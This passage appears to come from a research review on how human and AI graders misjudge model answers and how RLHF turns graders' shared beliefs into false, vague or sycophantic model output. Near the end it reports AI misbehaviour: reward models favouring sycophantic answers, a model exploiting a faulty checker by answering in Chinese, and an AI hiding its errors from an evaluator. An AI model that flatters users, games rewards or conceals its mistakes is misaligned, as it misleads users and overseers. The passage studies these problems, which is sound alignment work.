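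Several results indicate that the judges' own knowledge caused the errors. A judge's accuracy hardly changed when the key was its own wrong answer, so the judges could follow a false key that they had no reason to dispute. They lost more accuracy on facts that never change, which they probably knew well, than on facts that change quickly. The researchers also read 50 of GPT-4o's explanations for verdicts that had become wrong when it reasoned step by step. In all 50, it had overruled the key. In one case, the key gave Bing Russell, an actor, as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and GPT-4o rejected the matching answer because the enemy is really Shere Khan.

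The researchers tried four remedies on GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy fell when a wrong key replaced the right one, so smaller numbers are better.

| Instructions | General, random key | General, plausible key | Science, random key | Science, plausible key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Use only the key and ignore outside knowledge | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
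| Examples of correct grading with wrong keys | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reason step by step | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reason several times and take a majority vote | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Telling GPT-4o to ignore its knowledge helped, especially with random keys, but most of the problem remained. Reasoning step by step helped when the key was plausible but made things worse when it was absurd, perhaps because it gave the model more chances to detect that the key was wrong. A majority vote couldn't help much with random keys because the model tended to repeat the same mistake.

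No human graders took part, so these figures don't show how often people overrule a key. GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ so much that there isn't a typical figure even for AI judges. The standard instructions didn't warn that the key might differ from what the judge knew, so a sensible person who found Joyce John II listed as a goalkeeper might reject the key as a clerical error and ask a supervisor. But many of the Plymouth students judged the logic problems by belief despite clear instructions, so it would be unwise to assume, without testing, that telling human graders to ignore outside knowledge works.

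### When the answer key is at fault

A judge is sometimes right to overrule the answer key. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, describe a question about the largest city in Ohio. The key lists Cleveland, which is out of date. A model correctly answered Columbus, but an AI judge that had only the key gave it no credit.

Feng and colleagues collected 26 answers that a public dataset marked as wrong but that human annotators found to be factually correct. AI judges that saw only the dataset's reference answers gave the 26 answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1. Judges that also received facts from other sources gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. In a later sample of 998 answers, they estimated that about 30 percent of those the dataset marked as wrong were factually correct, while only about 4 percent of those it marked as correct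 were factually wrong. In this dataset, the errors from grading strictly by the reference answers were mostly rejections of correct answers.

The judge that rejected "Columbus" followed the standard, since that answer doesn't match the key. The mistake is recording "doesn't match the key" as "false". A human grader who accepted "Columbus" anyway would have made the data more accurate, but a developer who saw only her verdict couldn't have distinguished it from belief bias.

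Feng and colleagues designed a grading form that keeps the two standards apart. An AI judge first compares the answer only with the key, and a match normally earns full credit. If the answer doesn't match, the judge consults a short note of facts from Wikipedia. A model prepares the note from the question alone, so the answer can't influence which facts it contains. The judge relies on its own knowledge only if the note doesn't settle the matter, and an answer it then considers correct gets 0.75 for this step instead of 1.

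On new answers, this form had an average error of 0.077, counting correct and incorrect answers equally, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight conventional methods. But on answers that the dataset marked as correct, a simple right-or-wrong comparison with the key had a lower error (0.192) than the form (0.244). A developer with a complete and current key may therefore gain nothing from the extra steps. Human graders could answer the same questions in the same order, although Feng and colleagues tested the form only on AI judges.

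### Leniency that has nothing to do with belief

A grader can also accept an unsupported claim because the rest of the output is good. Researchers usually count a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence in it. A summary with four supported sentences and one unsupported sentence fails this test, but a grader who goes by her overall impression may well pass it.

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether the average or the lowest sentence score better describes human verdicts on a summary. Their four widely used datasets had one human label for each summary but none for individual sentences, so five AI judges scored the sentences. On two datasets, the human labels correlated more strongly with the average than with the lowest score for all five judges. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. For Qwen3-32B, the judge that made the fewest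 errors, the correlation on the largest dataset was 0.47 with the average and 0.39 with the lowest score.

The AI judges' own mistakes could produce this pattern, because one wrongly flagged sentence reduces the lowest score to 0 but barely changes the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person label 492 sentences, and calculated that the judges' error rates were low enough for the comparison to be valid. They also examined summaries that people had passed although all five judges had flagged the same sentence, and a human reviewer confirmed that 61 of 78 flagged sentences were unsupported. However, the original human labels came from projects with different instructions, and others had later converted them to yes or no. Some of those annotators may not have been told to apply the strict rule.

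This habit of averaging is easy to mistake for belief bias. Suppose a summary of the sugar research contains four sentences that the source supports and a fifth, absent from the source, saying that sugar makes children hyperactive. A grader who believes the fifth sentence may pass the summary because of that belief, or she may be averaging and would have passed it with any unsupported sentence there, even one she disagreed with. If graders who reject the claim about sugar pass the summary just as often, averaging is the better explanation. Asking for a verdict on every sentence would reduce the problem but might not remove it. When Zhang and colleagues divided sentences into smaller claims, human verdicts on whole sentences again followed the average more closely than the strict rule.

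## Study designs that separate projection, imputation and belief bias

A grader who passes a five-sentence summary because she likes the last sentence gives it the same mark as a grader who passes it after averaging over all five. A simple calculation shows that misreading is just as hard to detect from marks alone.

### Three graders with the same scores

Suppose a grader marks answers to yes-or-no questions as true or false. She has no reference material, so she marks an answer true whenever it seems to agree with her own belief, which is right with probability a. When an answer contradicts her belief, there is a probability p that she misreads it as agreeing.

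If she is right about a question, the correct answer agrees with her and she approves it. If she is wrong, the correct answer contradicts her and she approves it only by misreading it. For wrong answers it is the other way round. This gives two approval rates:

correct answers approved = a + (1 − a)p

wrong answers approved = (1 − a) + ap

If a grader is right 80 percent of the time but misreads one in ten of the answers that contradict her as agreeing with her, she approves 82 percent of correct answers and 28 percent of wrong ones. If she misread none, she would approve 80 and 20 percent. Misreading does more harm than good here because she is usually right, so most of the answers that contradict her are wrong. Her sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) falls from about 1.68 to 1.50.

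A lenient grader with the same beliefs might read everything correctly but approve one in ten of the answers she disagrees with. She would also approve 82 percent of correct answers and 28 percent of wrong ones. So would a grader who understands the answers but assumes, for one in ten of those she disagrees with, that the model had a good reason it didn't mention. One of these three graders is projecting, one is lenient and one is imputing, but no number of verdicts will show which is which. A developer would need to know because stricter instructions might correct the leniency but would do little for a grader who thinks the answer agrees with her.

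A researcher can identify the projecting grader by asking all three graders what the answers claimed. If each grader sees 100 answers that contradict her beliefs, each will approve ten. Only the projecting grader will describe any of the claims wrongly, and she will do so for the ten answers she approved. To tell leniency from imputation, the researcher also has to ask what the answers left out.

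None of the three shows belief bias. To measure that, researchers have to ask graders a question on which their own opinion shouldn't count, such as whether a given source supports the answer.

### A content question about AI answers

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) included such a content question in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. They showed 304 Americans 24 claims each, half factual and half matters of opinion. For each claim, participants marked their belief on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI response, said which side the AI had taken, and set the slider again. They misidentified the AI's side in 712 cases (9.8 percent).

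These mistakes changed how people seemed to respond to the AI. Participants who had misread a response moved away from the AI's actual position 75 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for those who had read it correctly. Overall, 19.3 percent of responses moved away from the AI's actual position, but only 12.2 percent moved away from the position participants thought it had taken. More than a third of the apparent movement away from the AI's position was therefore due to misunderstanding, which could be detected only because the study included the content question.

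The 9.8 percent combines errors towards the reader's own view with errors away from it, though, so it doesn't measure projection. People who were less certain beforehand misread the AI slightly more often, whereas social judgment theory predicts the largest distortions among people with firm views. Many of the errors may have been slips or confusion. For the factual claims, the AI answered a related question, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and participants had to work out whether its answer made the claim true or false. They could also earn a bonus for accurate fact-checking, but not for reporting the AI's side correctly.

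### Building the experiment

An experiment on graders should start by recording what they believe, although asking may affect how they grade. Blackwell et al. (2025) describe this problem in political surveys, where asking people about their party first may lead them to see what follows in a more partisan light. Some studies have found such effects lasting for weeks. But if researchers ask afterwards, the material may already have changed people's minds. Researchers can ask the belief questions some time before the grading and hide them among many unrelated ones. They can also ask a random group of graders only after the grading, to test whether asking early changes the scores.

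Each AI answer then needs a second version that makes the opposite claim in nearly the same words. For the chatbot's sentence, this might be, "Controlled trials have found that sugar makes children hyperactive, though many parents report no effect." Each grader sees only one version. Clumsy wording should lower the ratings of both versions, whereas a belief that raises the rating of one should lower the rating of the other.

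If a language model writes the twins, it may make one sound more certain than the other. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies how such rewriting distorts the certainty of a claim, and offers a way to check. Participants saw a scientific finding written by a person beside a model's version, without knowing which was which, and rated which one expressed the claim more confidently. Researchers could run the same test on their twins and discard pairs that don't sound equally confident. They should use raters from both sides of the question, since a claim may sound more confident to someone who agrees with it.

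The researchers also attach a short source passage to each answer. The table shows the four combinations for a grader who believes the answer to the underlying question is "yes".

| The answer claims | The source says | Does the grader agree with the answer? | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | No | Yes |

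A grader who believes "yes" and judges support by her own opinion will give the right verdict when the source says "yes" and the wrong one when it says "no", whatever the answer says. For graders who believe "no", the agreement column reverses, which makes eight combinations of belief, answer and source. Truth has to vary as well, so the true answer should be "yes" for half of the topics. Some of the sources will then be false, like the altered records that Kochelka and colleagues used, and the researchers should tell participants so at the end.

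### Three questions and their order

The grader answers three questions about each item. For an item about sugar, they would be "According to the answer, does sugar make children hyperactive?", "Is that true?" and "Does the passage support it?" The first question, which asks what the answer claimed, shouldn't mention the grader's own views, because mentioning them made Kim and colleagues' question ambiguous.

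Graders' answers to one question can affect their answers to another, even when the questions are asked separately. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowd workers some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant to the prompt shown, but their facts were just as accurate. The workers still rated them as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge each fault separately where possible. Apparently, a bad impression on one question affected their answers to others. An experiment on graders should therefore have some people answer only one of the three questions, so that researchers can measure how much the other questions affect the answer.

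The order of the questions also matters. Graders who first have to say what an answer claims may read it more carefully and so make fewer of the mistakes the researchers want to count. Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect. Overall scores reflected errors more closely among workers who had also checked the answers for specific errors than among workers who gave only an overall score. But if graders are asked about content last, those who have just failed an answer may describe it in a way that justifies their verdict.

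Another reason for caution about asking first is that having to write down an interpretation might encourage graders to treat it as settled. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, model people who interpret ambiguous evidence according to what they already believe, then update their beliefs as if the interpretation were the evidence. Suppose a grader is 70 percent sure of her view about sugar and reads an evenly balanced answer. She should stay at 70 percent. If she interprets the answer as evidence that is twice as likely when she is right as when she is wrong, and updates by Bayes' rule, she moves to 82 percent. The researchers tested their model online with summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty, and the results were consistent with it.

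So graders should give the content report and the verdict in random order, and one group should give only a verdict, as in ordinary grading. If the content reports are much the same in both orders, neither problem is serious.

Researchers should also pay graders a bonus for accurately reporting what an answer claims, scored against a key that independent readers from both sides have agreed on. Someone who dislikes an answer may say it accuses parents of lying because she wants to complain about it, and a bonus gives her a reason to report what she thinks it claims. Only a random half of the graders should be eligible, because graders seldom get such a bonus in practice. Researchers can then measure how much misreading remains among graders offered the bonus, and use the other half to estimate how common misreading is under normal conditions.

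### Counting misreadings

Everyone makes some careless mistakes, and these have to come out of the count. For a single answer, the effect of belief on reading is:

projection = P(reads "yes" | believes "yes") − P(reads "yes" | believes "no")

Suppose the model's answer is "no", but 14 percent of believers and 4 percent of sceptics report it as "yes". If careless errors are equally common in both groups, the estimated effect of belief is ten percentage points. About 125 independent readings from each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. The estimate would be negative if graders showed contrast, meaning they read the answer as further from their own view than it is. If some believers show contrast and others assimilate, reading the answer as closer to their view, the two effects can cancel out, which is a reason to record how firmly people hold their views as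 well as which side they are on.

Measuring belief bias only among graders who read the answer correctly could understate it, because believers who correctly read an unwelcome answer may be more careful than other believers or less committed to their belief.

A better way is to tell everybody the correct reading before they give a verdict. Washburn and Skitka did this in *Science Denial Across the Political Divide*. They randomly assigned people to a study whose results either fitted or conflicted with their attitude on an issue such as carbon emissions. Participants first worked out from the numbers what the study had concluded. Washburn and Skitka then told them the correct interpretation and asked how much they agreed with it and trusted the study's researchers. They found that liberals and conservatives were similarly motivated to deny results they disliked. Misreading can't easily explain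 these judgments, because people made them after learning the correct interpretation. However, distrusting a surprising study can be reasonable, so agreement and trust don't isolate belief bias. Asking whether a passage supports the answer would come closer to isolating it.

### Telling misreading from filling in

A grader may report the wrong claim because she misread the words or because they were vague enough for her to fill in her own ideas. Researchers can investigate this by varying how plainly the answer contradicts her belief. The plainest version might be "No, sugar does not make children hyperactive." A less direct version is "Trials have not found that sugar makes children hyperactive," and a vaguer one is "Parents often blame sugar, but the trials point elsewhere." Independent readers have to establish what each version conveys, since the vaguer ones also claim less.

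Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) used the same approach with political candidates, running experiments in which candidates stated their positions with varying precision. Voters took an optimistic view of where an ambiguous candidate from their own party stood. If graders do the same with AI answers, believers should misread the vague version much more often than sceptics, and the difference should shrink as the wording becomes plainer. If a gap in support verdicts persists even when the answer is an outright "No", that would point to belief bias instead.

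*Republicans and Democrats process the implied meanings of Trump and Harris differently* (Dolan, 2026) reports experiments in which people were more likely to pick up what a politician's sentence implied if they shared the politician's party. A listener who misses an implication may have given the speaker less benefit of the doubt, rather than replaced the implied meaning with her own opinion. A grader who distrusts chatbots could do the same with a vaguely worded AI answer, so the plain version is needed as a baseline.

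### The omission test

To test for imputation, researchers write two versions of an answer, one with a particular statement and one without it, and ask graders whether the answer made that statement. For the sugar grader, the statement could be that the trials used too little sugar. Some people say "yes" to almost anything, so the test also needs foils, which are omitted statements that the grader disbelieves.

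Suppose graders wrongly say that an answer included 30 percent of the omitted statements they believe and 12 percent of those they disbelieve. General yes-saying accounts for 12 points, and the other 18 estimate imputation. Sensible-sounding statements might attract more false recognition regardless of what graders believe, so the test should use statements that one group believes and another disbelieves. The answer should stay on the screen, as it does in ordinary grading, because otherwise the test measures memory, as the one by Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues did.

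Some additions are legitimate inferences. *Attentional Competition and Semantic Integration in Low- and High-Span Readers*, a study of reading, treats such inferences as a sign of successful comprehension, not as errors. A grader should therefore be able to answer "stated", "implied" or "neither", and researchers should leave out any statement that most of the intended audience would infer.

What graders want to be true may affect their judgments, as well as what they believe. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet studied games in which one player chooses what information to disclose and the other interprets it. The second player should be sceptical, since someone who holds back precise evidence often has an unfavourable reason. Compared with a neutral setting, players were less sceptical when scepticism would have led to an unwelcome conclusion about themselves, but no more sceptical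 when it would have led to a flattering one. Graders seldom have their self-image at stake, but a grader who has publicly defended a view about sugar might, so experimenters could ask graders which answer they hope is right.

The omission test doesn't detect graders who credit the model with knowledge while admitting that the answer never mentioned it. To detect them, researchers could tell a random half of the graders that the sugar trials used a placebo, then have everyone mark the reasoning in an answer that doesn't mention placebos. If both halves agree that the answer left this out but the informed half gives it higher marks, the informed graders may be crediting the model with what they have just learned. Or learning about the placebo may have made them agree more with the conclusion. If so, they should also give higher marks than the uninformed half to an answer that reaches the same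 conclusion for an openly bad reason.

The table shows the pattern that each effect should produce on its own. These patterns follow from the definitions and are not experimental results.

| Measurement | Projection | Imputation | Belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of a stated claim that contradicts the grader | Often wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Plainer wording of that claim | Fewer misreadings | No change in reading | No change in reading |
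| Omitted statements she believes, compared with foils | No difference | More often reported as stated | No difference |
| Support verdicts once she knows what the answer states and omits | Her opinion stops mattering | Her opinion stops mattering | Her opinion still matters |

Real graders will probably show a mixture of these effects. If p is the chance that a grader misreads a contrary answer and approves it, and l is the chance that she approves one she has read correctly, she approves a fraction p + (1 − p)l of contrary answers. An approval rate of 10 percent could come from a p of 5 percent and an l of 5.3 percent. The design lets researchers estimate p and l separately.

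### Beliefs come with other differences

Oversight experiments that sort judges by prior belief can mistake the effects of other differences between judges for effects of belief. People who believe that sugar makes children hyperactive are less likely than sceptics to have studied neuroscience, for instance, and may be less used to phrases like "controlled trials have not found". If they misread the AI's answer more often, unfamiliarity could be the cause. On climate change or gun control, belief is also tied to party, and party to trust in experts and in technology companies. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) makes a similar point about political disagreement. When researchers observe people's beliefs only once, a difference between two people might come from their prior beliefs or from the news sources they use.

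The twin answers help separate poor reading from projection. Believers who are poor readers should misread both versions, while believers who project should have trouble mainly with the one that contradicts them. But the twins can't rule out the effect of familiarity. A person who has read many articles blaming sugar will find another one easy to follow because she knows the arguments, whether or not she agrees with them.

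Random assignment deals with this more thoroughly. Researchers can choose a topic on which graders have no opinion, such as an obscure food additive, and randomly assign each grader a briefing that early studies either linked the additive to restlessness or found no link. All the graders then read the same AI answers. The two groups should be alike in education, politics and reading skill, so any systematic difference in how they read the answers comes from the briefing. The briefing is evidence, so it may legitimately affect their verdicts on truth, but it shouldn't affect what they think an answer claims or whether they think a passage supports it.

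Beliefs acquired five minutes ago are weak, though, and the theory of assimilation and contrast is mostly about people with firm commitments. A null result for food additives therefore wouldn't show that graders read answers about abortion fairly. A grader might also misremember something from the briefing as part of the answer, and that confusion would look like projection. An experiment that used both kinds of topic could establish cause with the additive and measure the size of the difference on a subject people care about.

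### Confident wording

Graders may also respond to an answer's tone, whatever they believe about its subject. Hosking and colleagues provided early evidence of this in 2023. They instructed several language models to write in either an authoritative tone or a cautious, uncertain one, then asked crowd workers to flag factual errors with the help of Google or Wikipedia. The researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves.

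| Instruction to the model | Answers that crowd workers flagged | Answers that the researchers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' count, the authoritative answers contained the most errors, but the workers flagged the fewest in them. However, the instructions changed content as well as tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and contained fewer facts that could be wrong. The researchers also acknowledged that their own annotations weren't strictly unbiased.

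Wu and colleagues controlled content better by having a model rewrite each response in a hedged or emphatic tone without altering its substance. Participants moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones, so the most assertive wording wasn't the most persuasive. Tone did not significantly change how often people mistook the AI's side (246 errors for hedged responses, 218 for neutral and 248 for emphatic). At least in this experiment, tone affected what people believed more than what they thought the AI had said, so its effect is more likely to be mistaken for belief bias than for projection.

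Seeing how confident an AI is can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 participants. Those who saw only an AI's answer got 69.0 percent of questions right and ended with an average confidence of 77.7 percent. Those who also saw the AI's confidence got 69.9 percent right and ended with an average confidence of 84.5 percent.

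The same problem arises when the grader is an AI model. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports how easily a language model abandons a correct answer after reading a note that argues for a wrong one. Assertive wording raised the error rate by 16 percentage points compared with hedged wording, or by 27 if the note also gave a reason. Attributing the note to an organiser or a professor instead of another participant added about 10 points, or 25 with a reason. These figures come from one model in one language.

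To separate tone from agreement, researchers can write each twin in both a hedged and an assertive style. If graders pass assertive answers more often whichever side the answers take, tone is the cause. If they do so only for answers they already agree with, belief and tone interact, and researchers would miss this if they varied only one of them.

### Who the grader thinks wrote it

Labels that name a text's author have a similar effect. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. The researchers chose fairly neutral topics and randomly told each participant that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or told them nothing about the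 source. People had written all the comments with AI assistance.

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments averaged about 3.84 and received similar ratings under every label. The "human" label therefore raised ratings mainly for unsound comments, narrowing the gap between the two from well over a point to about half a point. Participants who thought a human was mainly responsible also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they checked less carefully.

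In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect with health advice. They showed 40 people without medical training answers by health professionals and by GPT-4o, each labeled correctly for some readers and incorrectly for others. Trust averaged 3.80 out of 5 for answers labeled "human" and 3.67 for those labeled "AI". The actual source made more difference, with GPT-4o's answers averaging 3.85 and the professionals' 3.62. Eye-tracking showed that people looked at the label more often when it was "human" and at the answer more often when the label was "AI".

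The two studies had different results for AI judges. All the models Sun and colleagues tested judged the same answer more trustworthy under a "human" label, while the three models that Nahar and colleagues compared with people gave similar ratings under every label. This may be because Sun and colleagues asked about trust and Nahar and colleagues asked about logic. A label is arguably relevant to whether a source deserves trust, but not to whether an argument is valid.

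Graders usually know that a model wrote what they are reading, so the label is the same for every answer and can't explain why they favour one over another. Authorship becomes a problem when developers mix in answers written by people for comparison, or when a grader guesses from the style who wrote an answer. An experiment should give every answer the same label and ask graders afterwards who they thought had written it. Of the 505 people who rated the comments on news stories, 90 couldn't correctly identify the label they had been given.

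## What a model learns from graders who reward agreement

One grader's biased score does little harm, but developers train a reward model on many scores, then train a language model to earn as much reward as it can. If most graders share a belief, the language model can learn to give that belief as its answer to almost everybody.

### From a majority's belief to a false answer

The standard formula connecting rewards with graders' choices is called the Bradley-Terry model. Solved for the difference in reward between answers A and B, it gives

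r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

Here P is the probability that a grader prefers A to B, and the right-hand side is the log-odds of that preference.

In a hypothetical comparison, graders see two answers to a parent's question about sweets. One correctly says that trials have not found that sugar makes children hyperactive, and the other wrongly says that they have. If 70 percent of graders prefer the false answer because they believe it, the reward model learns to give it ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, more reward than the true one.

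The developer then trains the language model to maximize reward minus a penalty for diverging from the original model. The penalty discourages strange text that the reward model overrates. If the penalty has strength β, ideal training multiplies the odds of the false answer by exp(0.85/β). Suppose the model initially gives the true answer 80 percent of the time, so the odds of the false answer are 0.25. With β = 1, those odds rise to 0.58, and the model gives the false answer about 37 percent of the time. With β = 0.2, they rise to about 17, and it does so about 95 percent of the time.

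The table repeats the calculation for other majorities. The 59 percent is the share of the American public who, in the survey by Macdonald and colleagues, thought sugar makes children less attentive. The calculation assumes that graders choose based only on their own beliefs.

| Graders who prefer the false answer | Its extra reward | False answers after training, β = 1 | False answers after training, β = 0.2 |
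|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 17% | 8% |
| 59% | 0.36 | 26% | 61% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 37% | 95% |

Training makes the model more truthful if fewer than half of the graders prefer the false answer, and less truthful if more than half do. With such a majority, a weak penalty can leave the model more one-sided than the graders. A model that starts out strongly favoring the true answer is harder to shift. If it began 99 percent truthful, a 70 percent majority would raise its false answers to only 2 percent at β = 1, but to 41 percent with the weaker penalty of β = 0.2.

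Developers can also use a reward model without further training, through best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes several answers and the one with the highest reward is kept. If false answers always get higher rewards than true ones, a model whose answers are true 80 percent of the time will give a false answer about 89 percent of the time when it writes ten.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Roughly, training makes a behaviour more common if it appears more often in the starting model's highest-reward answers than in its other answers. Their proof assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. A real reward model also generalises across questions, so labels on other health topics could reduce the error about sugar or make it worse.

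### Why more labels don't remove a shared error

Graders who know the evidence can still choose the wrong answer because they are tired or click the wrong button. If each of them does this independently 30 percent of the time, the true answer's reward will be 0.85 higher than the false one's. The false answer will still get a majority by chance about 5 percent of the time with ten labels, but almost never with 100.

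When 70 percent of graders share a mistake, more labels only give a more accurate estimate of what graders prefer, which is the wrong answer. A larger panel didn't correct the shared mistake in the earlier example based on the sugar survey either.

Random errors still weaken the reward for the truth. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a public dataset. Swapping about 16 percent of the labels halved the average difference in reward for a small reward model, while it took about 33 percent to do the same for a larger one. When half the labels were swapped, so that they contained no information about preferences, reward still tended to rise with an answer's length.

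Errors that look random may be systematic. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets of human ratings and found that graders' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions, so they didn't average out as random noise would. Removing the most inconsistent graders reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

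Some systematic errors are also easier for a model to exploit than others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatic checks, reports that errors a model can't turn into extra reward behave much like noise. But in one case a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. A common belief about sugar is easy to exploit because a model can earn extra reward just by repeating it.

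### When vague answers earn the most

So far, every grader has understood both answers, but misreading can change which answer wins. A believer might read the vague reply from earlier, "It affects some children more than others," as saying that sugar has a strong effect, while a sceptic might read it as saying that sugar hardly matters.

Suppose again that 70 percent of graders are believers. Each grader prefers an answer that seems to agree with her and chooses at random if both do. The vague answer then beats the true one 85 percent of the time, because all the believers and half the sceptics choose it. It beats the false one 65 percent of the time, because all the sceptics and half the believers choose it. If graders make each comparison equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are about 0 for the true answer, 0.9 for the false one and 1.6 for the vague one. A model that initially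 gave the vague and false answers 10 percent of the time each would, after training, give the vague one about 32 percent of the time at β = 1 and about 97 percent at β = 0.2.

Believers and sceptics both approve of the answer, but they are approving of different claims, neither of which the answer states. The developer might mistake their shared approval for success.

Graders may also dislike vagueness, which would reduce or reverse the vague answer's advantage. In this example, the vague answer beats the false one if believers choose it over a plain statement of their own view at least 29 percent of the time. Below that, the false answer, which plainly agrees with the majority, wins.

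Nobody seems to have tested whether misreading leads reward models to favour vague answers. The closest evidence concerns hedging, which one reward model penalised rather than favoured. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that the model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing doubt −1.86. But hedging and vagueness are different. "Trials have not found an effect, though a small one is possible" is hedged but fairly precise, while "It affects some children more than others" is vague and sounds certain. A reward model that penalised only hedging could make a language model less precise as well as more confident.

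Theoretical work has studied a similar problem, in which people see only part of what an AI system did. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a person compares two attempts at a task, both of which contain an error. She prefers the one in which the AI hid the error, so training rewards hiding it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes treating feedback as information about what the evaluator believes the AI did. If a grader read her own belief into a vague answer and approved of it, her approval would then be treated as approval of the claim she thought she had read.

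### Pleasing the grader and pleasing the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. It is easy to confuse with the effect of graders' beliefs, but they differ because the grader and the user are often different people.

A parent might write, "I've read that sugar doesn't make children hyperactive. Is that right?" A sycophantic model would say yes because the parent seems to think so, while a model that has learned its graders' majority belief that sugar does cause hyperactivity would say no. If the parent believed in the effect, both models would give the same false answer. Researchers can distinguish the two by varying the user's stated opinion while keeping the question the same. An answer that changes with the opinion indicates sycophancy, while one that is false for every user may come from the graders' beliefs.

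Shapira and colleagues explain that graders can cause sycophancy in two ways. A grader may choose an answer that agrees with the user because it seems supportive, even if she doesn't share the user's belief. Or she may share the user's mistaken belief and choose the answer that matches it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes the question and labels the answers, but haven't tested this. Balancing the users' opinions wouldn't necessarily help, because if graders reward agreement with both believers and sceptics, the reward model can learn to reward agreement itself.

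### Evidence from graders' choices

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) looked for this reward in existing data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful answer, and used a language model to compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then predicted the workers' choices from these features with 71.3 percent accuracy, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data.

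Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer workers preferred, although truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance that workers would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. But a feature that raises that chance from 50 to 56 percent adds about 0.24 to the reward, which at β = 0.2 would more than triple the odds that the model gives an answer with that feature.

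Another experiment tested agreement with false beliefs. For each of 266 misconceptions, a model wrote persuasive answers that agreed with it and others that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. Crowd workers without internet access usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer for almost half of the hardest ones. The workers weren't the users who held these misconceptions, so they had little reason to favor answers that flattered those users. Some workers who preferred the sycophantic answers may have shared the misconceptions, and others may have found the answers convincing, but the results don't separate these groups.

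Sharma and colleagues also found that training against this reward model did not increase every kind of sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling reduced two of the kinds they measured. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so graders' choices can't be its only cause.

More recently, Shapira and colleagues tested reward models directly. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on these questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

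*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026), an analysis by researchers at Meta, makes graders look less to blame for sycophancy. The researchers point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They used an AI judge to rate how much each answer in three datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The judge matched the majority human label on 92 percent of 299 test items.

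Each gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | Gap for all claims | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers choosing as if they were the user) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
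| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In every dataset, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. When one agreed more, people often preferred it because the user was right. The main exception is the large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people rated answers to their own questions. This fits the conjecture about people labelling their own conversations, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions.

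These studies show that graders sometimes reward agreement with the user. None of them recorded what the graders believed about each question beforehand, so we can't tell from them how often this happens because the grader shares the user's belief.

### Learning to convince people who can't check

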